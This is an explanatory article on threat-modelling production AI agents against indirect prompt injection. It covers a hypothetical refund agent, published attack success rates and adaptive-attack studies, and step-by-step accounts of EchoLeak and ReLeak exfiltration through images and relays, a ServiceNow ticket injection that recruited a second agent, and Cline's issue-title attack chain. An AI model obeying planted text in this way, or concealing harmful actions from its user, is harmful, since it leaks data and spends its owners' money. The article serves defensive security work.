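# Threat-modelling a production AI agent that can be manipulated through the content it retrieves

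## What does it mean for an agent to be manipulated through what it reads?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and chooses which one to call next to finish a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a payment system, and the agent uses them with permissions that its owner has granted. Most useful work also requires the agent to read things that outsiders wrote. An outsider who knows or guesses this can put instructions into an email, a web page or an attached document, and if the model follows them, it does so with the owner's permissions. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) notes that agents inherit this weakness from the language model at their core. The consequences can be more serious than a chatbot's bad answer, because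 an agent can take actions such as sending money.

Riley Goodside showed that text given to a model for translation could override the instruction to translate it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker never interacts with the system directly, but plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it.

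### One ticket, from arrival to refund

In a hypothetical example, an online kitchen-equipment shop has used a customer-support agent for six months. The agent's users are the shop's support team, whose standing request is to resolve the next ticket in the queue. Customers are not its users, but they write much of what it reads.

Anyone with the support address can send a ticket with files attached, even if they have never bought anything. Employees write the internal wiki, which includes the refund policy, and any employee can edit any page. In the customer database, the shop's order system fills in most fields, customers type their own names and delivery notes, and staff and the agent add remarks.

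The agent can send email to any address, change customer records, and issue refunds of up to $200 each without approval. The payment service enforces that limit and holds larger refunds for a supervisor, but there is no daily limit. The agent accesses the database through a single service account that can open every customer's record, including those unrelated to the current ticket.

Suppose a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived with a cracked lid, attaches a photograph and asks for her money back.

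1. The shop's software opens a session, meaning one run of the agent with a fresh context. The context is the text from which the model works, and at this point it holds the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the support team's request.
2. The model outputs a request to fetch the next ticket. The software fetches it and adds the customer's message and photograph to the context.
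3. The model outputs a request for her order history. The software queries the database through the service account and adds the rows it gets back.
4. The model asks for the wiki page on damaged goods, which allows a full refund within 30 days if a photograph shows the damage. That page goes into the context too.
5. The model outputs a request to refund $64 on the order. The software passes it to the payment service with the agent's credentials, and the payment service pays, since the amount is under $200.
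6. The model requests an email to the customer and a short note in her record. The software sends the one and saves the other, the session ends, and the software clears the context.

Agents that use tools generally divide the work as in those steps. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request with a tool's name and some arguments, and application code carries it out and sends the result back to the model along with the whole conversation so far. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation and return the result to the model before the customer's application receives anything, so a team that inspected only its own code would miss part of what its agent reads.

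The credentials belong to the software around the model. The payment service received the kettle refund as a well-formed request from an account entitled to make it. Such a request contains no record of which sentence in the model's context led to it.

### Why planted text can redirect the loop

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write the loop down formally. At round *k* the model selects an action *a*ₖ, either a tool call or "stop", on the basis of the context *c*ₖ₋₁. The software executes the call and gets back an observation *y*ₖ. Slightly simplified, the context then grows by one step:

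*c*ₖ = *c*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ (*a*ₖ, *y*ₖ)

where ⊕ means appending. An attacker who controls a single observation *y*ⱼ therefore has a hand in every later choice, because the model selects the next action from a context that contains *y*ⱼ, and the one after that, until the session ends. The undefended agent that Wen and colleagues tested fell more often to text planted in the first tool result than to text planted later, which is what one would expect if each further step gives the text another chance.

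Manipulation can have two effects, which can occur together. In control-flow manipulation, the agent calls a tool that the task did not require. For example, it responds to a ticket about a late parcel by sending an email that contains somebody else's order history. In data-flow manipulation, the agent calls the tool it would have called anyway, but with altered arguments. For example, it refunds a kettle for $190 instead of the correct amount. The second effect is harder to spot in a log because the sequence of calls is the same as for a normal ticket.

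Wen and colleagues define an injection as any divergence between the contaminated run and the clean one, in either the agent's actions or its observations. This is broader than a security team needs, because the planted text is itself a changed observation and so counts as an injection even if the agent's actions stay the same. Changes in the actions are the ones worth looking for.

Tickets are supposed to change what the agent does, within limits. The agent was right to pay the refund requested in the kettle ticket, so telling it to ignore all requests in tickets would not help the shop. But an attacker can write a ticket that closely resembles a legitimate one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks seen in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Filtering incoming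 text for these attacks is much like filtering it for lies, often without the context needed to recognise them.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers met a similar-looking problem decades ago with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can get the database to run SQL by typing it into a name field. The fix is to use a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder and sends the visitor's input separately. The database engine then treats the input as a value, no matter which characters it contains.

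In 2022, Willison hoped the same fix would work here, with one slot for instructions and another for blocks of data. But his own post described a GPT-3 model that took "instruction" and "input" separately and still followed instructions placed in the input. By April 2023, he had added that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the fullest explanation of why an agent can be manipulated through what it reads. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. Because the engine handles the two differently, developers can enforce the difference. A language model uses all of its input in the same way, to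 predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). David C notes that researchers are trying to mark passages as data and to train models to give priority to their instructions over anything in the data that looks like one. But the model still processes both in the same way, so neither approach can enforce the difference as a database does. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

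This argument is about guarantees and doesn't estimate how often a given model will follow planted text. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says in *Zero risk isn't the job* that this frequency has been falling, though not to zero. The argument still allows firm limits on a system that contains a language model, but it implies that those limits have to sit outside the model.

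### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection and instead think of the model as a confused deputy. This is an old computer security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

The term "confused deputy" comes from a story that Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, calls nearly true. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler (the program that translates source code into something a machine can run) had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing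 records.

Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which authority to use for each file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the company would give it one for the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

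The support agent is in the compiler's position because it holds the shop's authority over refunds and records but works on text from people who have no such authority. A programmer could fix the compiler by finding the line that writes debugging output and making it use the user's authority. A language model has no equivalent line to fix, because it produces the refund request from the entire context at once, including both the developer's instructions and the customer's message. This is why it is called "inherently confusable". David C advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, planning as though the attacker could use the agent's tools directly, and considering whether a language model suits the job at all if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

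A fair objection is that people also lack an enforced boundary between data and instructions, yet companies still let them handle refunds. OpenAI compares agents to human support workers, who act for an employer but hear all day from strangers, some of whom lie or threaten. The employer expects some of these strangers to succeed, so other systems cap the refunds a worker can give and flag suspicious emails. The comparison also supports the NCSC's conclusion, because sensible employers don't rely on workers never being fooled.

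### Direct injection, plain fraud and the agent's own mistakes

In direct prompt injection, the instructions arrive through the user's own input. The user is often, but not always, an attacker trying to get a chatbot past its rules. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, the employee launched a coding agent with it, and the agent sent login credentials to an outside address. Anthropic classes this as direct because the text came through the user rather than through content the agent fetched. Greshake and colleagues had earlier listed the same trick, getting people to paste in text, as a way to deliver an indirect injection. Anthropic's usage is more useful for an assessment because it sorts attacks by the channel a team would have to inspect.

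In that usage, a customer who plants instructions in a ticket to the shop is carrying out an indirect injection, even though she typed the words herself, because the agent's user is the support team. If the shop put a chat window in front of the same agent and treated customers as its users, the same message would count as a direct injection, with the same possible harm.

An agent can also do damage with no attacker involved, for example by refunding the wrong one of two similar orders. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also lists harmful behaviour by uncompromised models separately from attacks through adversarial data. The distinction matters for testing because a large enough sample of ordinary tickets will reveal the agent's mistakes, but an attacker looks for an input that no ordinary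 ticket contains and can send it again after finding it.

The line between manipulation and plain fraud is less clear. A customer who sends a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle supplies a false fact, not an instruction, and a human clerk might have paid her too. Since the money leaves by the same route in either case, the shop can decide how much to allow through that route without settling which of the two occurred.

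### Threat model, read path and act path

A threat model is an account of how a system could come to harm. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of practitioners, describes threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight security and privacy concerns. Its four general questions are what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether the response was good enough. These questions also apply to agents, with some adjustment. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security, and respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

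In the adapted version, a team answers three questions about an agent that outsiders may manipulate. The first is what the agent touches, including both the systems it can reach and the people who can write what it reads. The second is what harm could follow if somebody else chose its actions. The third is whether reading and acting are separated by a check outside the model that holds even when planted text has taken over. The team can answer all three without predicting whether a particular piece of text would manipulate the model. Clinton's team at Anthropic reviews proposed agents with a similar list, and also asks whether the logs would let anyone distinguish the agent's actions from a user's.

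Two terms make the third question precise. The read path is the route content takes from its author into the agent's context. The act path is the route by which the agent's output affects a system, a person or an outside destination. OpenAI uses a close equivalent from conventional security engineering called source-sink analysis, in which an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

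A read path starts with whoever wrote the content, and the tool that fetched it can be a misleading guide to who that was. The agent reads delivery notes from the shop's internal database through the shop's own service account, but customers typed them. The notes are therefore untrusted content, which Clinton defines as anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. The remark that the agent saved in the kettle customer's record is a subtler case. Saving it ended an act path, but the next session that opens her record will read it, so text from one ticket can affect how the agent handles another.

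For the kettle ticket, the read path ran from the customer through the support mailbox and the ticket system into the model's context. The act path ran from the model's refund request through the shop's software and the payment service to her bank card. The only check on the refund that did not depend on the model was the $200 limit, and the $64 refund was well below it.

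## How likely is it that planted instructions will work?

The $200 limit on the shop's refunds matters only if planted text gets the model to request a refund. Researchers measure how often such attacks work by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for current models range from zero to more than 90%. Some of that spread comes from real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in test methods.

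Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has at least four published attack success rates. In an open competition, 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt worked 4.7% of the time on a benchmark of stronger attacks from Gray Swan, an AI security firm. In Anthropic's browser test, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. All four rates can be correct because they were measured under different conditions. To use any of them, a team has to know what work the agent was doing, how many tries the attacker had, and whether the attacker could revise the text after seeing it fail.

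### The newest figures

The most recent independent numbers come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it takes its attacks from public competitions to break AI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A team that chooses its model on price alone could end up with one that is almost certain to be compromised within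 15 attempts.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claims successful attacks against frontier models from every provider. It also calls its benchmark the only known one to break Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure.

AI laboratories publish their own injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but some publish more than others. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared four developers and found that Anthropic had published tests for four kinds of work, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none. OpenAI's test used known attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a newer OpenAI model's robustness score, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.9%.

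Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark and on three further tests, which cover coding, computer use and browser use. Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool, generated the attacks for coding and computer use and improved them by trial and error. Professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) supplied the attacks for browser use. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with every try.

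The competition in which Opus 4.5 scored 0.5% was open to the public and ran for three weeks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. In seven others only the action counted, and in two only the answer. Gray Swan ran the competition. Several laboratories sponsored it and some of their employees co-wrote the paper, so it was independent of any one developer but not of the industry.

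| Test | Work the agent was doing | Tries allowed | Could the attacker adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker, as reported by iAfrica | Agent tasks with planted instructions | 15 | No, attacks came from earlier competitions | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |
| Gray Swan's early-2026 benchmark, in Anthropic's card | Tool use, coding and computer use | 15 | No, same reason | Opus 5 2.0%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
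| Anthropic, coding | 40 scenarios | 200 each | Yes, but against earlier models | Opus 5: 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic, computer use | 14 scenarios | 200 each | Yes, directly against the test cases | Opus 5: 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Anthropic, browser | 129 scenarios | 10 each | Anthropic calls the test adaptive | Opus 5: 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios; none with safeguards |
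| Dziemian and colleagues | 41 scenarios of tool use, coding and computer use | No fixed number | Yes, people saw each response | 0.5% (Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of attempts |

The Opus 5 figures in the coding and computer-use rows are for the model with extended thinking and no added safeguards. In coding, probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them reduced the rate from 0.56% to 0.18%.

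A model can resist planted instructions well in one kind of work and poorly in another. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts and, without safeguards, in 29.7% of browser attempts. The shop's agent reads messages and calls business tools, so it most resembles the tool-use scenarios in the competition. Attacks in those scenarios had the highest success rate of the three settings, at 4.82% of attempts compared with 2.51% for coding.

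The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants in the competition succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts, counting drafts they looked at and abandoned. Of the roughly 68,000 attacks they thought good enough to submit for judging, about 13% succeeded. Neither rate predicts how often attacks would succeed against a working agent, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

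More realistic evidence may be coming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the competition since late 2025. It also describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on production agents together with the software around them.

### When the attacker can adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks is easy to do and repeat, but it makes the defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's rules), using attacks tailored to each defence. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

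The study used four kinds of attacker. Two were programs that improved an attack by trial and error, one through reinforcement learning and the other by generating variations and keeping the best. The third used the model's internal gradients to work out which changes to the text would help. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest. On a subset of scenarios that allowed a comparison, the program that generated variations succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

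The defences covered most of what a vendor is likely to offer: special wording in the prompt, extra training on known attacks, detectors that screen text, and checks that are supposed to be secret from the attacker. Two prompt-wording defences let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks. Once the search program could adapt, they let through over 95%. The strongest detector failed 71% of the time.

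These are worst-case results, because the attackers had large computing budgets and their search program received each detector's confidence score after every try. A stranger who emails the shop gets no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences limited what the agent had permission to do, so their failure is not evidence that a refund cap would fail.

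Developers have since started using adaptive attackers in their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, and reports that the company's latest models already get near-perfect scores on the commonly used robustness tests. Those tests therefore no longer separate a strong model from a very strong one.

Running a large number of test attacks can also mislead. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm on attack tools that find one working trick and reword it thousands of times. The researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and a second copy on 4,282 from another. Unfamiliar attacks then hijacked the first copy in up to 19 of 40 tasks and the second in up to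 11. The sample is small, and the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups it tried.

The team's own method produced agents that blocked all but 0.5% of off-the-shelf attacks. Attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. These results, on small models, are much better than those of the 2025 defences, but the agents still did worse against persistent attackers than on the fixed test.

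A score of zero needs the same caution. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. One researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. Anthropic's browser test recorded no successes in 129 scenarios with safeguards on. If a team's own agent were a random draw from the same pool, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. That bound may not hold in practice, because attackers choose their targets and methods deliberately.

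### Why a rate per attempt understates the risk

Nothing stops a customer whose first ticket fails from sending another. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each malicious ticket has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A team that treats a 1% success rate as negligible therefore underestimates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

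Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be checked against tests that report results for both one attempt and many. In the next table, the first two rows come from Anthropic's Opus 5 card, the third from The Decoder, and the fourth from VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
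|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

Measured risk rises steeply with the number of tries, but less steeply than the formula predicts, mainly because successes cluster. In Anthropic's computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of these successes, about 15, were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. Using the average rate, the formula predicts that 200 tries at each scenario would break about nine of them.

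The published average success rate of 0.54% is less reassuring than it looks, because it combines 13 scenarios that held with one that broke, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. A team does not know in advance which of these its agent will resemble. If it resembles the one that broke, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine tries.

Attempts also depend on each other because attackers learn what works and reuse it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Over the whole competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

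An attacker can also rent access to a similar model, practise on it, and send the shop only the text that worked. Success depends on the practice model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If somebody is checking the logs, a run of failed attempts from one address is a warning, and the shop can block the sender before the hundredth ticket. A team that wants to rely on this has to know that it would notice the failures.

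### What people have found on the live web

A success rate measures how often an attack works once somebody has made it, not how often anybody tries. The public web is the easiest place to look for attempts. For an April 2026 post, *AI threats in the wild*, Google's threat-intelligence researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of known injections. Most pages containing such phrases are articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had a Gemini model judge whether the suspicious text belonged where it appeared, then checked the results by hand.

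Much of what remained was not a serious attack. Some site owners had hidden jokes for AI assistants to act on. Others wanted to shape assistants' summaries, promote their business in them, or keep AI systems off the site. The researchers also found a few attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete files on the reader's machine, and judged most of these to be experiments or pranks. They found little use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

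The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which supports Google's view that interest is growing. But the increase is relative to a base the post describes as small, covers three months, and counts only pages that matched known phrases, so a team cannot use it to predict how many attacks to expect.

In the same week, Forcepoint, a security company, published a more alarming account, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It documents ten live websites with planted instructions. The attackers' aims included a $5,000 payment, a donation to a link the attacker chose, theft of an API key (a password that one program uses with another) and deletion of files. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon, and takes the detail in the payment instructions as a sign that their author meant them to be carried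 out.

But he names no victim and documents no agent that made a payment or deleted anything. Several of the ten also fit Google's milder categories. One site asks AI readers to credit its author and mention that he is available for consulting, and another tries to get them to write a poem about corn. Both studies show that people are putting instructions where agents will read them, but neither is evidence that those instructions have caused harm.

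Both searches were also limited to known phrases on public pages, so they would miss an attack worded like an ordinary complaint, the kind OpenAI reports as most effective in practice. They could not cover the private mailboxes or ticket queues where the shop's agent does most of its reading.

### Which likelihood an assessment should assume

Recent results give good reason for optimism. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same attacks on two Gemini models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic cut the 15-attempt attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. The title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to the zero in the browser test. Most of the planted text found so far on the public web is crude, so a strong model with good safeguards will probably ignore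 nearly all of it.

That reasoning holds for text the agent comes across by chance. It is weaker against someone who has picked a target, because that person chooses the content, sees at least some of the results and may try again. Gavish (2026), from Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and then moves on from.

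For planning, a team should assume that planted instructions will work whenever an outsider can write something the agent reads and the agent can take a consequential action. A consequential action is one that discloses protected data, moves money, changes records or production systems, or makes a commitment on the organisation's behalf. This is a worst-case assumption, not a prediction about the next ticket. Teams need it because the published evidence doesn't include the rate that matters, which is how often the most determined attacker would succeed against their own agent.

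A model that fails 2% of the time and one that fails 94% of the time will both let the attacker through eventually, so a team can treat them the same way when deciding whether a dangerous path is open. The difference does matter when the team is choosing a model or deciding which of several agents to fix first.

A low success rate can also help justify accepting a risk, provided that something outside the model limits the total loss and the organisation could recover from it. The rate should come from tests in which attackers could adapt, using the same model, tools and safeguards as the production agent. It should cover at least as many attempts as an outsider could make before anyone noticed. When the model version changes, the rate no longer counts until somebody repeats the test.

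Suppose that each malicious ticket sent to the hypothetical shop has a 0.2% chance of producing an undeserved $200 refund. On the independence formula, 100 tickets give the attacker an 18% chance of at least one success, and the expected loss is $40, which the shop might reasonably accept. But if the wording that finally works keeps working half the time, as it did in the competition's reruns, the next 100 tickets would cost the shop about $10,000, because the payment service has no daily limit. With a limit, the shop could use the 0.2% to estimate how often it would lose that amount. There is no equivalent sum for an email that sends other customers' order histories to a stranger, and the shop could not get the data back after the first success.

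## What route did documented attacks take from reading to acting?

If the shop's agent leaked order histories, it would probably do so through its email tool. Researchers have got data out of other agents in less obvious ways, including through an image in an answer and a ticket the attacker was already allowed to read. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail to trace the injected text from where someone placed it to where it took effect, or would have. In at least four of them, an independent boundary (a check outside the model, such as a permission, a spending cap or a person's approval) was missing or had a gap.

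### EchoLeak: an email and an image

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chat history. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, a research group now part of the network-security company Cato Networks, got Copilot to leak information it found in those sources.

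The researchers put their instructions in an email, which anyone who knew an employee's address could have sent. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The email stayed in her mailbox until she asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved it as relevant. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many subjects that staff ask about. Microsoft ran a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model, but it let these through because they were worded as if for the email's recipient and never mentioned AI.

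The planted text was then in the same context as the employee's conversation and everything Copilot had fetched for her. The researchers still needed a way to get data out, because outsiders could not open Copilot and Copilot could reach only the organisation's own resources. They wrote the planted text so that Copilot's answer would include an image whose web address contained the stolen data. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer would be enough to send the data to that address.

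Microsoft had two defences against this. It stripped external links and images from Copilot's answers, but missed one of the alternative ways of writing them. It also restricted the browser to loading images from a list of approved domains. One of those domains belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that fetches other web addresses on request, so the browser's image request could reach the attacker's server through Teams.

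The list of approved domains sat outside the model and worked as written, but it failed as a boundary because a service on the list would forward requests to servers that were not on it. Ravia places the fault earlier, arguing that an email from outside should not be able to direct the model to internal data. No control in Copilot enforced that rule, and he calls the failure an "LLM scope violation".

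Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The vulnerability's identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft patched its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, as Information Security Buzz notes. Before the patch, customers could have done little, since Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack.

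The patch did not stop emails from steering Copilot. In December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three new chains from the same laboratory, each of which again started with an email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the exits as an image address, a link in a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a second-hand account of Cato's tests, adds some detail:

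- The image request went through Bing, so a Microsoft service again acted as the relay.
- Copilot saved a file in the company's own storage with the data in a link. Microsoft's background software followed the link one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file.
- The code sent data straight to the attacker's server from an environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outgoing traffic.

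Microsoft fixed the three between September 17 and November 15, 2026. Their discovery supports Ravia's diagnosis. As long as outside text can direct the model to internal data, the vendor has to find every exit for that data before an attacker does. The third exit is also a reason for a team to test a documented network block before relying on it.

### ServiceNow: a ticket and a second agent

ServiceNow sells IT help-desk software to large organisations. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes several agents that can hand work to one another. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security vendor AppOmni, planted text in the description of a help-desk ticket, using an account that could create tickets but not read anyone else's.

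An administrator then used an agent to read and categorise the ticket. The planted text told the agent to copy the description of a second, confidential ticket into the first, and to look for another agent if it could not do this alone. The agent recruited a record-management agent, which could read, create and update records. By default, these agents act with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. The confidential description ended up in Costello's ticket, where he could read it.

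No data left ServiceNow in this test, so a rule blocking outgoing traffic would not have stopped the attack. The shop's agent could leak data in a similar way, because its job includes replying to the customer who wrote the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an account the administrator role and, where email was available, to send records to outside recipients.

ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout, and its access rules correctly stopped Costello's account from opening the second ticket directly. When the agents requested the same ticket, however, ServiceNow checked the administrator's rights, because nothing in the request identified the person whose text had caused it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. The missing boundary was human approval before a privileged agent changed a record, which ServiceNow offers as a supervised mode.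 Costello reports that the attack works only when tools run without it.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, but left the feature on by default. ServiceNow's position is defensible, since AppOmni itself says that settings within the customer's control made the whole attack possible, but several of those settings are defaults. Agents that a customer publishes to the same channel automatically join one team and become discoverable to one another, often without the customer realising. In The Hacker News (2025), Costello called the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

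He told AdExchanger that the only fix was to put a person in the loop, and conceded that this would undercut the automation. His report also recommends splitting agents into small teams, which would limit the other agents a manipulated agent could recruit but would not stop the manipulation. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, so it benefits from customers' concern, but the test is specific enough for a customer to repeat. The vendor regards the behaviour as correct, so it may never release a patch.

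Other companies' systems have shown similar trust between agents. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a Russian news report, describes demonstrations by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US government, among others. One agent passes planted text to another as an ordinary task, and the second agent accepts instructions it might have refused from an outside source. In some scenarios, the second agent's server then sends requests to internal services that outsiders cannot reach. Google treated its part as a bug in a database tool, which followed redirects to internal addresses without checking them properly. It fixed the bug with a list of permitted addresses.

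### Cline: an issue title and a shared cache

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs by its own count. In December 2025 its maintainers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to triage issues (bug reports and requests) filed on the project's GitHub page. Khan found in *Clinejection* that the set-up inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore put text in the prompt by opening an issue.

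The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, the maintainers had also let it run shell commands, so it could run any program on the temporary machine that hosted it. That machine shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. GitHub uses the cache to store files so that a project's automated jobs don't have to fetch them again each time.

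From there the route had five steps:

1. An attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a software package.
2. The agent installs it, and the package's set-up script runs the attacker's code.
3. That code replaces files in the shared cache with altered ones.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files and runs them.
5. The attacker's code, now inside the nightly job, sends out the credentials for publishing Cline.

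The model was involved only at step 2, where it made a bad decision. Khan tested that step on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran the command every time. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, against which only 0.5% of attack attempts had succeeded in the open competition. The attack may have worked more often here because the title was inside the developer's own prompt, which the model had less reason to treat as untrusted than a tool result.

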